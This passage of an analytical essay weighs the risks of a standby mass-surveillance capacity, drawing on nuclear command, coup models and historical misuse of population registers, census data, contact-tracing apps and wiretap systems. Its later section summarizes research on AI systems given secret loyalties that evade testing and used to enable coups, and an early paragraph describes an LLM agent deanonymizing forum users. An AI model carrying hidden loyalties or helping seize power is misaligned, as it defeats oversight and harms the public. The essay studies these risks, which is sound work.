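AI could recheck each flag before any officer leaves the station. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on anonymous online profiles in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They removed the direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, then asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to answer in nearly all the other cases. Each profile took minutes and cost $1 to $4, whereas a human investigator might need hours.

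In another test they matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles in two steps, a quick search for similar profiles and then careful reasoning about the best candidates. With the system set so that 99 percent of its matches were correct, search alone found 4.4 percent of the true matches, and adding the reasoning step raised this to 45.1 percent. Applying a similar reasoning step to 8 million flags, at $1 to $4 each, would cost $8 million to $32 million, which is very little compared with the wages of the officers it might spare.

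If the second check were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave about 8,000 innocent people and 7,840 real plotters flagged. About half the remaining flags would be correct, and ordinary police forces could probably handle them. But the mistakes would probably be related. Both checks might flag a chemistry teacher with an unusual hobby, for the same reasons. In the worst case, the second check would repeat all of the first check's mistakes and clear nobody.

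A deeper difficulty is that nobody has a large collection of known would-be destroyers on which to train or test a detector, whereas Lermen and colleagues knew the right answers and could score the agent against them. Current systems work best when given specific people to look for. London's ten false alerts came from more than 3 million scanned faces. At that error rate, a worldwide search would produce about 27,000 false flags, and nearly a quarter of all flags would be real, but the rate comes from recognizing faces, and a photograph doesn't show what someone intends.

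Germany's passenger screening also relies mostly on known suspects. Heise reports that in 2024, comparisons with police databases produced 207,409 hits, while comparisons with suspicious patterns produced 6,831. Investigators reviewed them all and passed on about 90,000, which led to 1,525 arrests. Errors may also affect some groups more than others. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people in London's false alerts were Black, though the police said the sample was too small to show a bias.

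### Why full dormancy is hard

A system that nobody uses may not work when it is needed. The American Emergency Alert System lets the president speak on every television and radio station. The FCC (the US communications regulator) and the federal disaster agency held its first nationwide test on November 9, 2011. TV Technology's *FCC report gives EAS infrastructure passing grade* puts the success rate at 83 percent for broadcasters and 73 percent for cable operators. Radio World's *FCC Lays Out Path for EAS Future* reports that sound quality was poor across the country and that many stations didn't know which other station to monitor for the alert. The FCC judged the design basically sound, but the system only had to pass on one message, which is far easier than finding an unknown bomb maker.

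Realistic tests also need real people's data. For half of its first-pass flags to be correct, a detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in a million. To be 95 percent confident of that accuracy, testers would have to run it on about 3 million innocent people without a false alarm. Volunteers might not resemble the rest of the population, so testers would be tempted to use everyone's records.

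The US Transportation Security Administration gave in to a similar temptation and violated people's privacy when it tested Secure Flight, a system for checking passengers against terrorist watch lists. The federal auditor GAO (2005) found that the agency's contractor had collected more than 100 million commercial records, including names, birth dates and phone numbers, without telling the public. The agency wanted to see whether the extra data would reduce false alarms, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (2005).

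Staff need practice too. Germany's passenger screening has 227 posts and cost about 9.4 million euros to run in 2024, not counting wages. Its investigators work on real cases all year, and its managers can point to arrests. Managers of a system that waited for a catastrophe would have no similar results to show when seeking funding. Even without a bad motive, they could keep their staff busy and protect their budget by looking for missing children, then burglars. A useful standby system would therefore probably run at a low level all the time, with rules about what its staff may look for.

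### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear commanders have long had to keep a system ready while preventing its misuse. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma" in his testimony to the US Senate, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders it, even after a devastating attack, and must never go off by accident or without authorization. Measures that help with one can weaken the other. Letting junior commanders launch makes it harder for an enemy to disable the arsenal with a surprise attack, but it also makes an unauthorized launch more likely. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that such arrangements raise the risk of nuclear use even if neither side crosses an established red line.

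Engineers have eased the dilemma in some cases. Some American weapons carried permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. Cryptography might similarly block surveillance unless several independent parties consent. But Feaver emphasizes procedures more than hardware, and people most of all. He warns of a "paradox of control", in which tight restrictions lead subordinates to invent workarounds that their superiors may not know about. If a monitoring station required three people to sign off on every search, for example, they might share their passwords so that any one of them could approve a search alone.

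Locks also protect better against outsiders than insiders. Bostrom notes that at one point during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The last protection in such a case is that subordinates may refuse to obey. Feaver says that a nuclear launch system with no people in it has been possible for decades, and that every generation of leaders has considered the idea foolhardy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that automated police and armies could remove this protection, because a dictator would no longer depend on supporters who might desert him.

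"Never" is harder to enforce for surveillance than for bombs. Everyone notices a nuclear explosion, but an officer who looks up his former wife, or a minister who reads a rival's messages, may leave no trace that outsiders can see. A surveillance system can also do great harm without ever being fully activated.

### Three possible holders

National governments could probably act fastest on their own territory, since they already have police, courts and access to phone records. Their systems would mainly threaten their own residents, especially opposition parties and minorities, who could at least hope for help or refuge abroad. But a germ that kills billions could come from any country, so Bostrom considers it unacceptable for even one state to lack the means to stop its release. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99 percent chance of activating its system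 in time, the chance that all of them would succeed would be only about 14 percent.

One dominant state could instead act for everyone. Bostrom says this would in theory suffice, and that his argument doesn't require the state to use only fully legitimate means. A single government can decide within hours, but enforcing the decision abroad would take much longer unless it already had sensors and forces there, and a nuclear-armed rival could refuse to comply. Foreigners would be in the most danger, because they would live under the dominant state's surveillance without a vote in its elections. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that becoming dominant could be dangerous too, because a country falling behind might use force to stop its rival from pulling further ahead.

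An international body could cover every country, and if its members shared control, no single government could easily turn it against its rivals. It would probably also be the slowest option. The World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic on March 11, 2020, but the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a decision, didn't pass its first resolution on the disease until July 1. The Council also has no police of its own, so it would depend on the national forces it was supposed to supervise. A body with such vetoes would mainly threaten weak states without powerful allies.

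Such a body would be much faster if it had its own forces and a leader who could act without a vote. But it would then threaten everyone, since nobody could flee to a country outside its control. Bostrom calls this a "single point of failure" and thinks a global institution might also be more prone to bureaucratic paralysis and less responsive to the public.

A mixed arrangement might avoid some of these problems. Governments could keep the sensors and the police, while international inspectors checked that each national system worked and that nobody was misusing it. But the inspectors would need extensive access to every country's security services, and it is hard to imagine the United States, China or Russia agreeing to that before a disaster.

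## How does holding such a capacity tempt people to misuse it?

Good conduct by the body that holds a standby capacity today doesn't guarantee good conduct by later holders. Julian Sanchez, then a researcher at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this point in June 2013 using an example of cameras in homes, which Bostrom later quoted. Sanchez argues that even if officials followed the warrant rule scrupulously for many years, the cameras would be difficult to remove and "too potent a tool of control" in the wrong hands. He lists panic and malice as motives for misuse, along with officials' misplaced confidence in their own secret judgment of the public good.

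Roger Pilon and Richard Epstein had defended the NSA's phone records program partly by arguing that critics could not cite one abuse in 12 years. Sanchez replied that the program was so secret that no public record of abuses could exist. He also thought their argument missed the main issue, which was whether the system tilted the balance between state and citizen too far, even if nobody had yet misused it.

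In Lawfare (2014), Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution countered that he also had to take it on faith that the police and the FBI were not raiding his house or tapping his phones. This is a good reply to the view that a power is intolerable merely because someone could abuse it, but it is weaker against Sanchez's cameras. People know when the police raid their house, and no police force has enough officers to raid every house in a city on the same night, whereas a camera network could watch every house at once without anyone noticing.

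### Where the word "turnkey" comes from

A turnkey product is one that the buyer can use at once. The idea appeared in the surveillance debate before the word did. In 1975 Senator Frank Church led an investigation of the American intelligence agencies, and on August 17 he discussed the NSA's technology on the television program *Meet the Press*. "I know the capacity that is there to make tyranny total in America," he said, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*. He compared the danger to an abyss from which no country could return. Church still considered the technology necessary for watching foreign enemies, so he asked for laws and supervision rather than its dismantling.

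In 2012, the journalist James Bamford interviewed William Binney, a former NSA official, for *Wired* about a $2 billion data center that the agency was building in Utah. Binney held his thumb and forefinger close together and said that the United States was "that far from a turnkey totalitarian state", as quoted by the digital rights group EFF (2012).

Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who leaked the agency's secrets, said that only policy restrained its surveillance system, in an interview filmed in Hong Kong on June 6, 2013, and transcribed in Democracy Now!'s *You're Being Watched* (2013). He predicted that a newly elected leader would cite some unforeseen threat, demand more power and "flip the switch". The result would be "turnkey tyranny", which the public could do nothing to resist.

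Sanchez did not use the word in his post. It appeared a day later in Salon's *Turnkey totalitarianism* (2013), which praised the post and quoted the passage about the cameras. Bostrom paired the same passage with the same phrase in 2019, but he was discussing a standby system, while Church, Binney and Snowden were talking about agencies that already collected communications every day. He concedes that building a standby system creates a risk even if the builders never intend to turn the key.

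### How a ready system leads to misuse

A standby capacity is especially useful for a self-coup, in which someone who already holds office lawfully seizes unlawful power. A president who plans one normally has to recruit loyal officers, find out who would resist and arrange the means to arrest them. This takes time and money, and every new participant might warn a judge or a newspaper. A standby capacity removes much of this work because earlier governments have already done it, openly and for a good reason.

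Suppose, for illustration, that each month of preparation carries a 10 percent chance of exposure. A plot that needs 18 months then has about a 15 percent chance of staying secret, while one that needs a month has a 90 percent chance. The shorter plot will also tempt people who would never have risked the longer one. But surveillance does not make the army obey. Peru's elected president, Alberto Fujimori, relied on the army's support when he closed Congress in 1992.

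A president can also misuse the system while appearing to follow the law, by declaring a false or inflated emergency. If the law allows activation only in an emergency, anyone who would gain from activation has a reason to claim there is one. Outsiders may be unable to check the claim. Bostrom notes that officials sometimes cannot explain a danger widely because the explanation would teach attackers how to cause it. Parliament would then have to rely on the word of the people who want the extra power. Bostrom also mentions Howard Morland, who revealed secrets of the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive* in 1979 and argued that letting a few experts put topics off limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual.

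This problem gets worse as true emergencies become rarer. If each year there is a 1 percent chance of a real emergency and a 2 percent chance that a government declares a false one, about two-thirds of declarations will be false. Some of these false declarations will be sincere. Security officials who spend their careers looking for a catastrophic weapon may see one in weak evidence, and ignoring a real warning is much more politically damaging than acting on a false one.

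#### Inheritance

Trustworthy builders may still leave the system to an untrustworthy successor. This risk accumulates with each election, succession or coup. If each new government has a 3 percent chance of being willing to misuse the system, the chance that at least one of the next 20 is willing is about 46 percent (1 − 0.97^20). At four years per government, that covers 80 years.

| Chance that a given government is willing | At least one of 5 | At least one of 10 | At least one of 20 |
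|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent | 18 percent |
| 3 percent | 14 percent | 26 percent | 46 percent |
| 5 percent | 23 percent | 40 percent | 64 percent |

The calculation assumes that each government has the same chance whatever its predecessors were like. This is probably untrue, since some countries have durable institutions and others do not. Suppose a country is equally likely to be sound, with a zero chance per government, or fragile, with a 6 percent chance. The average is still 3 percent, but the overall chance of at least one willing government in 20 falls to about 35 percent. For people in a fragile country, it is 71 percent.

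A government willing to misuse the system might also fail. If safeguards stopped half of the willing governments, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed would be about 26 percent. Dismantling the system after five governments would reduce the risk more, but Sanchez doubts that this would be easy. The chance of a real emergency also grows over the decades, so the table alone is not enough to decide whether to build the system. It does show that trust in the present government is a poor reason to build a system that will last 80 years.

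Foreign governments can copy the idea. Bostrom warns that even a surveillance project that worked exactly as intended might inspire others to build systems without the same democratic safeguards.

#### Function creep

Function creep is the gradual spread of a system to purposes beyond its original one. Each extension is small and has an obvious benefit, such as catching a child abuser, while the added risk is hard to see and falls on everyone. Officials do not always need a new law to extend a system. In December 2013, Julian Sanchez told a Senate committee that a pattern was emerging across several areas of intelligence. He said it began with powers that the public had understood to be limited when Congress granted them (*Statement of Julian Sanchez*, 2013).

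The NSA's phone records program relied on a broad reading of the word "relevant." The Patriot Act of 2001 let the government demand records that were relevant to an investigation. According to Sanchez's Cato Institute post, Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, defended the collection of all phone records on the theory that they would probably contain something relevant to some investigation at some point. James Sensenbrenner, who helped write the act, objected that Congress had meant specific information for specific investigations. Intelligence law also lets agencies keep and pass on evidence of ordinary crimes that they come across in foreign intelligence surveillance, even crimes unrelated to intelligence.

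The danger grows even if none of these steps is sinister. Every extension adds records and gives the staff more practice in searching them, so a ruler who later wants to misuse the system has less left to build. By then the public is also used to the system, and people accustomed to searches for burglars would see searches for protest organizers as one more category.

#### Insiders

Staff can misuse the system without activating it, because they need working access to maintain and test it. In the same Cato Institute post, Sanchez cites the Justice Department's inspector general, who found "widespread and serious" misuse of the FBI's powers to demand call records. Agents made false statements to phone companies and to the surveillance court, improperly obtained journalists' records, and used national security powers in unrelated cases. When colleagues discovered the violations several years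 later, superiors tried to cover them up.

Snowden claimed in the Democracy Now! transcript that he had the authority to wiretap anyone from his desk, including a federal judge or even the president, if he had the target's personal email address. Mike Rogers, then chair of the House Intelligence Committee, called this impossible. But nobody disputes that Snowden took a large number of secret documents out of the NSA, so its controls failed against at least one determined insider.

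A bigger system employs more insiders who could misuse it. The smaller staffing estimate for Bostrom's panopticon is 370,000 officers. If one in a thousand of them looked up a former partner, a creditor or a celebrity each year, there would be 370 abuses a year even if no politician gave an improper order.

Insiders can also watch the people who are supposed to supervise them. The Levin Center describes Project MINARET, in which the NSA monitored the communications of people on a watch list. The list included Church, two members of his committee (Walter Mondale and Howard Baker), and Otis Pike, who led the parallel House investigation. An agency that holds a legislator's private messages could threaten to leak them, and a legislator who merely suspects that the agency has them may ask fewer questions.

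#### Rivals for office

Politicians who don't want to misuse a surveillance system may still fight harder for control of it. Gordon Tullock's standard economic model of contests shows why. Two equally able rivals compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. In equilibrium, each puts in effort worth a quarter of the difference between winning and losing. If winning office is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, each puts in 25. If the winner can also use the system to inflict a loss of 100 on the loser, the difference doubles to 200 and each puts in 50.

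Fear of the other side raises the effort parties put into winning office as much as ambition does. Some of the extra effort may go into better campaigning, and some into fraud, violence or a refusal to leave office. A party that expects its rivals to misuse the system might also decide to misuse it first. Mutual fear would be enough to cause this, as in Bostrom's "safe first strike". A more powerful office may also attract worse candidates. If it raised the chance that a given government is willing to misuse the system from 3 to 5 percent, the chance of at least one such government in 20 would rise from 46 to 64 percent.

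### The guardianship dilemma

Armies pose a similar problem, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. A force strong enough to protect a state is also strong enough to overthrow its government. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites research finding that coups caused more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

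McMahon and Slantchev argue that a serious external threat makes the dilemma less severe. The usual view is that it makes the dilemma worse, because the ruler has to build a stronger army. But they reason that a general who seizes power also inherits the war, and power is worth little to him if he is about to lose it to an invader. By "external" they mean from outside the government, whether foreign or domestic, so a terrorist group with a dangerous germ could count.

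Their model has two players, a ruler and a general. To keep it short, the version below makes them equally competent.

1. The ruler gives the general a force of size m. The ruler's own guard has size 1.
2. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup. A coup costs him c and succeeds with probability m/(m + 1). If it fails, he gets nothing.
3. An outside threat of size T then arrives. If the general is still in place, he defeats it with probability m/(m + T), and if he is defeated he gets nothing.
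4. If he survives as a loyal general, he receives b, his benefit from the existing order. If he survives as the new ruler, he receives 1, which is more than b.

Loyalty is therefore worth b × m/(m + T) to the general, and a coup is worth m/(m + 1) × m/(m + T) − c. He prefers a coup when

m/(m + T) × [m/(m + 1) − b] > c.

A larger threat T shrinks only the first fraction, which lowers the gain from a coup while the cost c stays the same. For example, let b be 0.5, c be 0.1 and the size of the force, m, be 5. With no threat, the gain is about 0.33, well above the cost, and the general attempts a coup. If T is 12, the gain is about 0.098, just below the cost, and he stays loyal. With the same b and c, the largest force the ruler can safely create is 1.5 when T is zero and about 5 when T is 12.

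This works only if the ruler knows how large the threat is. McMahon and Slantchev think generals often know more, since assessing threats is their job. A ruler who assumes a small threat will have a loyal army that may be far too weak. A ruler who assumes a large one will still limit the army's strength somewhat, for fear of a coup, but will make it strong enough that disloyalty is worthwhile if the threat turns out to be small. In their model, uncertainty about the threat, rather than the threat itself, causes disloyalty.

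In a correction to the paper, McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found coups less likely when a country is at war, or even in a crisis. The finding fits their model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that officers at the front are too busy or too far from the capital to plot.

### Other models of the guardians

*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) examines how soldiers' distrust of a government's promises can lead to a coup. Its model counts the secret police as part of the military, which makes it especially relevant to surveillance. In the model, a rich elite can build a strong force to prevent democracy, then either pay the soldiers enough to keep them loyal or pay them less and risk a coup. If democracy comes anyway, the new government inherits the force. The soldiers know it will cut their numbers and pay as soon as it can, so they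 do not believe its promises and may seize power first.

An outside enemy also makes a coup less likely, because a government that needs its army for defense has a reason to keep its promises to the soldiers. Natural resources make coups against democracies more likely, because soldiers who take power also take the income from the oil or the mines. A surveillance system could also make a coup more tempting, since it would help whoever seized power to keep it.

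McMahon and Slantchev doubt part of this account. They point out that no government can disband an army overnight, so the continuing danger of a coup should give a democracy reason to keep paying its soldiers well. They also discuss a 2010 model by Timothy Besley and James Robinson, in which a ruler who cannot credibly promise high enough pay keeps the army small, which prevents coups but weakens the country's defense. McMahon and Slantchev object that the model doesn't explain coups, because none happen in it.

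Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can be disloyal to a dictator without revolting themselves, by doing nothing to stop an uprising. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have less reason to save the old ruler. Skilled surveillance staff would probably be in a similar position, because any new government would want their services. That could protect the public from a ruler whom the staff abandon, but a usurper could also expect to find the system fully staffed.

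### Holding the capacity in peacetime

The result about outside threats implies that a standby capacity is more likely to be misused in peacetime than in the emergency it was built for. Its builders have to make it large enough for a grave danger and then keep it through years without one. In the worked example, a general with a force of 5 stays loyal when the threat is 12, but in peacetime a coup is worth about 0.73 to the general and loyalty only 0.5.

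The temptation may be even stronger when an emergency ends. The threat has passed, but the sensors are still running, the forces are still mobilized and the public is used to obeying. Those who hold the capacity would then have more power than at any other time and the least outside reason to be loyal. A government that plans activation carefully but leaves deactivation for later therefore neglects the more dangerous step.

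In the model, a government facing no threat could keep a force of 5 loyal by raising the holders' benefit from the existing order to about 0.73, for example with high pay and secure careers, or by raising the cost of a coup to about 0.33. It could instead cut the force to 1.5, which is close to the answer in Besley and Robinson's model, but this would leave the society poorly prepared. Another possibility is a standby system that the holders cannot activate alone. The force they could use in a coup would then be smaller than the force the whole society could use in an emergency.

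The model leaves out the self-coup, since its ruler never turns on the public. One can adapt it by treating the government as the guardian and the voters as the ruler. The adapted version is not reassuring, because governments usually know far more than voters about secret threats, and McMahon and Slantchev blame disloyalty on that gap in knowledge.

### Guardians who cannot refuse

The Soviet plotters who held the nuclear briefcases in August 1991 still needed people to carry out their orders. Members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. The guardianship dilemma is a problem for rulers, but it protects everyone else, because soldiers who might overthrow a good government might also disobey a bad one.

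AI could remove this protection. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power without broad support. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone who helps build the systems might give them secret loyalties that testers fail to find, so that a standby capacity would already be under someone's secret control on the day it opened. A few people might also have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

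An unlawful order is more likely to be carried out when fewer people have to comply. As a rough illustration, suppose an order needs 100 people, each of whom independently complies with a probability of 95 percent. The chance that all of them comply is about 0.6 percent. If AI takes over all but five of the jobs, the chance rises to 77 percent. Real officers influence one another, and a coup can survive some refusals, so the true difference is probably smaller, though it would still favor the plotters.

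Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not think this outcome is inevitable. They propose that developers and governments make AI systems refuse to assist with coups, have auditors look for secret loyalties, and share control of the most capable systems among several parties. AI soldiers that reliably obeyed the law could be safer than human ones, since nobody could bribe or frighten them. But copies of one system are likely to behave alike, so a hundred copies might provide only one chance of refusal, whereas a hundred officers would each decide separately. Whoever can retrain the system can also remove its ability to refuse.

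The protection can weaken without anyone planning a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need their labor, taxes and military service. A government that relies on human security forces has to consider whether they will fire on their neighbors. As AI takes over policing and surveillance, perhaps simply because it is cheaper, the state needs less cooperation from the public and has less reason to respond to protest.

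Bostrom considers an extreme case of the same change. Mass killing by a government is usually against its own interest, because it would provoke revolts and ruin the economy. A centralized AI police force could suppress the revolts, and robots could do the work of the dead. He adds that a ruler with such a police force would not need to kill people to stay in power, and that an automated economy could support everyone well. But people's survival and welfare would then depend on what the ruler wants rather than on their ability to resist.

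Automation would also make it practical to keep the system fully dormant, because AI analysts and police drones would not need regular practice as human staff do. A government could store them for decades and start them in minutes. The system would be cheaper to keep and easier to leave unused, but there would be no staff to notice if its purpose changed, and there might be nobody inside it to object when it was activated.

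## What became of surveillance systems built for limited purposes?

Nobody has built a full standby capacity, so the nearest evidence comes from smaller systems built for one purpose and later used for another. In some cases the owner found the new use, as Israel's government did when it used the Shin Bet's phone database for contact tracing, and in others outsiders broke into the system.

### The Dutch population registers

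In 1936 the two directors of the Dutch population register, H. W. Methorst and J. L. Lentz, imagined collecting so much data on each resident that one could speak of "a paper human who represents the natural human" (quoted by the media scholar Young). Their aims were administrative. Methorst expected the register to simplify municipal paperwork and improve social research, according to *The Dark Side of Numbers*, Seltzer and Anderson's 2001 survey of how governments have misused population data. The Dutch had completed the system before Germany invaded in May 1940.

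In January 1941 the German commissioner in the Netherlands, Arthur Seyss-Inquart, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that hardly anyone is known to have refused. Of the 160,820 people who filled in the forms, the occupiers classed 140,001 as Jewish. Lentz's office made a separate card index of them, and officials stamped a "J" on their identity cards. The stamp let any policeman tell whether a passerby was Jewish, according to the history teaching site Lernen aus der Geschichte. The Germans deported 107,000 people and murdered about 102,000 of them.

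The registration was not secret, but the Dutch government destroyed much of the paperwork after the war. Historians have reconstructed events partly from lists that town halls copied for their own files. The comparison below uses figures from EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, a teaching text from a European network of Holocaust archives.

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
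| Jewish population | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
| Share killed | Up to 75 percent | About 40 percent | About 25 percent |
| Occupation government | Nazi civilian administration | German military | German military in the north and west; French government at Vichy |
| German police | About 4,700 | About 1,800 | About 7,400 |

Historians disagree about how much of this gap the registers explain. J. C. H. Blom, whose work Croes summarizes, thinks the near-complete registration and the hard-to-forge identity cards mattered most. Seltzer and Anderson also call the registers important. Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many refugees avoided registering.

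Croes and Peter Tammes tested such explanations by tracing 126,619 people on the lists of 306 municipalities. Towns registered Jews in the same way, yet 52 percent survived in Enschede and only 12 percent in Winschoten. Croes concludes that registration cannot explain the low national survival rate and puts more weight on how fiercely the German security police and their Dutch helpers hunted people in hiding. He also finds that, nationally, German Jews were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews, which conflicts with the point about refugees. But his figures come from the registration lists, so they would miss anyone who never registered.

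His evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion about registration. Registration was the same in every town, so it can't explain why survival rates differed between towns, but it may still explain why they differed between countries. If the registers had cut survival by 20 percentage points everywhere, the rates in Enschede and Winschoten would still be 40 points apart.

Comparing countries doesn't settle the dispute either, because the three differed in so many ways. France also had usable lists, and in July 1942 French police used names and addresses from French files to arrest almost 13,000 Jews in and around Paris. In September, after protests by church leaders and pressure from the United States, the Vichy government suspended large-scale arrests, and thirty German trains set aside for October went unused. In the Netherlands, the German police chief had already taken control of the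 Dutch police, and church protests did not slow the deportations. A good register probably made deportation faster wherever the police were willing to use it, but the number of deaths also depended heavily on who controlled the police.

The cases also show that a system's own staff may readily help misuse it. Seltzer and Anderson judge that careerism and professional zeal did more than ideology, patriotism or fear to draw statisticians into these abuses. The heads of the statistical agencies in France and occupied Norway themselves proposed new data collections that would have put vulnerable people at further risk.

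### Census data on Japanese Americans

Americans answered the 1940 census under a pledge of confidentiality. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau issued the first of several special reports on people of Japanese ancestry. It later gave the army maps showing how many of them lived on each city block, and it sent a senior statistician to San Francisco to help with their removal and internment. Because the maps didn't name anyone, the bureau could say that it had kept individual answers confidential.

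The Census Bureau could not legally hand over names until March 1942, when Congress passed the Second War Powers Act. Section 1402 of the act set census confidentiality aside, as Anderson and Seltzer explain in a later history. The bureau had helped lobby for the act, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). On August 4, 1943, the Treasury secretary asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area, and the bureau supplied them within seven days. The stated reason was a threat against President Roosevelt, but a man had made that threat 17 months earlier, on a train to an internment camp, and had since been hospitalized with schizophrenia.

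The disclosure stayed hidden for 64 years. The bureau had no record of releasing names and denied ever doing so. Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that in 2007 Seltzer and Anderson announced they had found the memos in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, who handled such requests. Seltzer took the quick reply as a sign that the bureau had done this before. But the records contain no similar request for Japanese Americans elsewhere, and the two researchers could not tell whether the Secret Service had watched anyone on the list.

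According to Fordham University's account of the research, the bureau had broken no law. The wartime provision expired in 1947, and in 1976 Congress removed most of the remaining language allowing the release of individual records, according to Anderson.

### Contact tracing in Singapore and Germany

Singapore launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing app, in March 2020 and later offered a small wearable token with the same function. Each device recorded which other devices had been nearby. According to a speech by the opposition Workers' Party (2021), ministers said from at least mid-2020 that the data would be used only to trace COVID-19 contacts. But when a member of parliament asked about this, Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, answered on January 4 that the police could obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including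 TraceTogether data.

The next day ministers disclosed that the police had already used it in a murder case, the South China Morning Post reported. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, told parliament that he had forgotten about the police power when he gave his assurances. If so, the new use required no planning, because a general power to demand evidence already covered the new database and nobody had written an exception.

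In *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), Singapore's Smart Nation and Digital Government Office admitted the government's error on January 8 and promised a law limiting police use of the data to seven categories of serious offense. The law broke the original promise but kept the exception narrow, and the police seem not to have used it. In *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*, Shanmugam (2022) told parliament that the police had requested the data only once, for a murder in May 2020. In this case function creep stopped at one exception, while the public was watching closely.

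Germany's Luca app had stronger safeguards. Customers scanned a code when they entered a restaurant or bar, and the app encrypted their details. Both the venue and the local health department had to consent before anyone could read them, and the department was allowed to use them only to trace infections. In late November 2021 a man fell to his death after leaving a restaurant in Mainz. DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) reports that police and prosecutors persuaded the health authorities to release the restaurant's data and then contacted 21 potential witnesses. 9to5Mac reports that they apparently did this by faking an infection at the restaurant.

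Press reports exposed the search in January 2022. The prosecutors conceded that they had no legal basis for it, and their preliminary inquiry found no other cases, according to The National's *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022). Luca's developers said they often received police requests and routinely refused them. The police could get the data without breaking the encryption or securing the company's cooperation, by going to the people entitled to unlock it.

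### The red codes in Henan

In April 2022 four rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan froze their customers' deposits. China was then using Covid-19 health codes, which showed on each person's phone as green, yellow or red. People with a red code could not board trains or enter most public buildings, and could be quarantined. In June, depositors who traveled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money found that their codes had turned red, although they had tested negative for the virus.

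Depositors compared notes online and saw that the red codes had gone to people with accounts at the banks, regardless of any outbreak. After a national outcry, the city's disciplinary commission announced on June 22 that officials had ordered red codes for 1,317 depositors, 871 of whom had not entered the city. It punished five officials and removed the most senior from his posts.

Henan is closer to the misuse of a standby capacity than the other cases, because the health codes could restrict people as well as track them. A handful of officials restricted the movement of more than a thousand people by changing entries in a database, without sending officers to anyone's door. The victims noticed within hours because their phones showed the color of their codes, whereas people whose names the Census Bureau had passed to the Secret Service had no such sign.

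### The Athens wiretaps

Outsiders can take over a surveillance system through a function that nobody is using. In January 2003 the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson delivered new software for the switches that route calls at Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. The software included part of a system for lawful wiretaps. One component copied calls and sent the copies to the police. A second, optional component let staff enter warrants and kept a list of them, so that an auditor could compare the active taps with those a court had approved.

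Vodafone had not bought the wiretapping option, so it had the component that copied calls but not the one that kept the list. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a Wall Street Journal account that says officially switching the feature on would have cost millions of dollars for extra hardware, software and passwords.

In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstruct the intrusion from testimony to the Greek parliament. In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened, intruders altered 29 blocks of code on Vodafone's switches while the switches were running. The altered code started wiretaps directly, without the official package, and sent copies of the calls to 14 prepaid phones. It stored the list of targets in a hidden part of the memory and removed itself from the displays that technicians used to see which programs were active. The targets were about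 100 people, including the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy.

The tapping was discovered by accident after one switch began reporting on January 24, 2005, that text messages from another operator had not arrived. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and on March 4 Ericsson reported finding unauthorized software. Vodafone's chief executive ordered its removal four days later, which probably warned the intruders. The company later upgraded two servers and wiped their access logs. The Greek government told the public in February 2006, and a regulator fined Vodafone 76 million euros that December. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who was responsible. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an American who had worked at the embassy.

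A dormant surveillance function can be easier to abuse than an active one. A police force that used the system every day could have checked the taps against its warrants, and its staff might have noticed an extra one. Vodafone had no reason to audit a feature it believed it didn't have. Anyone who keeps a surveillance system for emergencies has to pay people to guard it and look for intruders even while it is unused.

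### Salt Typhoon

American phone companies have had to build in wiretap access for the police since Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act in 1994. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers, whom Microsoft had named Salt Typhoon, had reached the systems that several companies use for these wiretaps. US officials link the group to China's Ministry of State Security, and China denies involvement.

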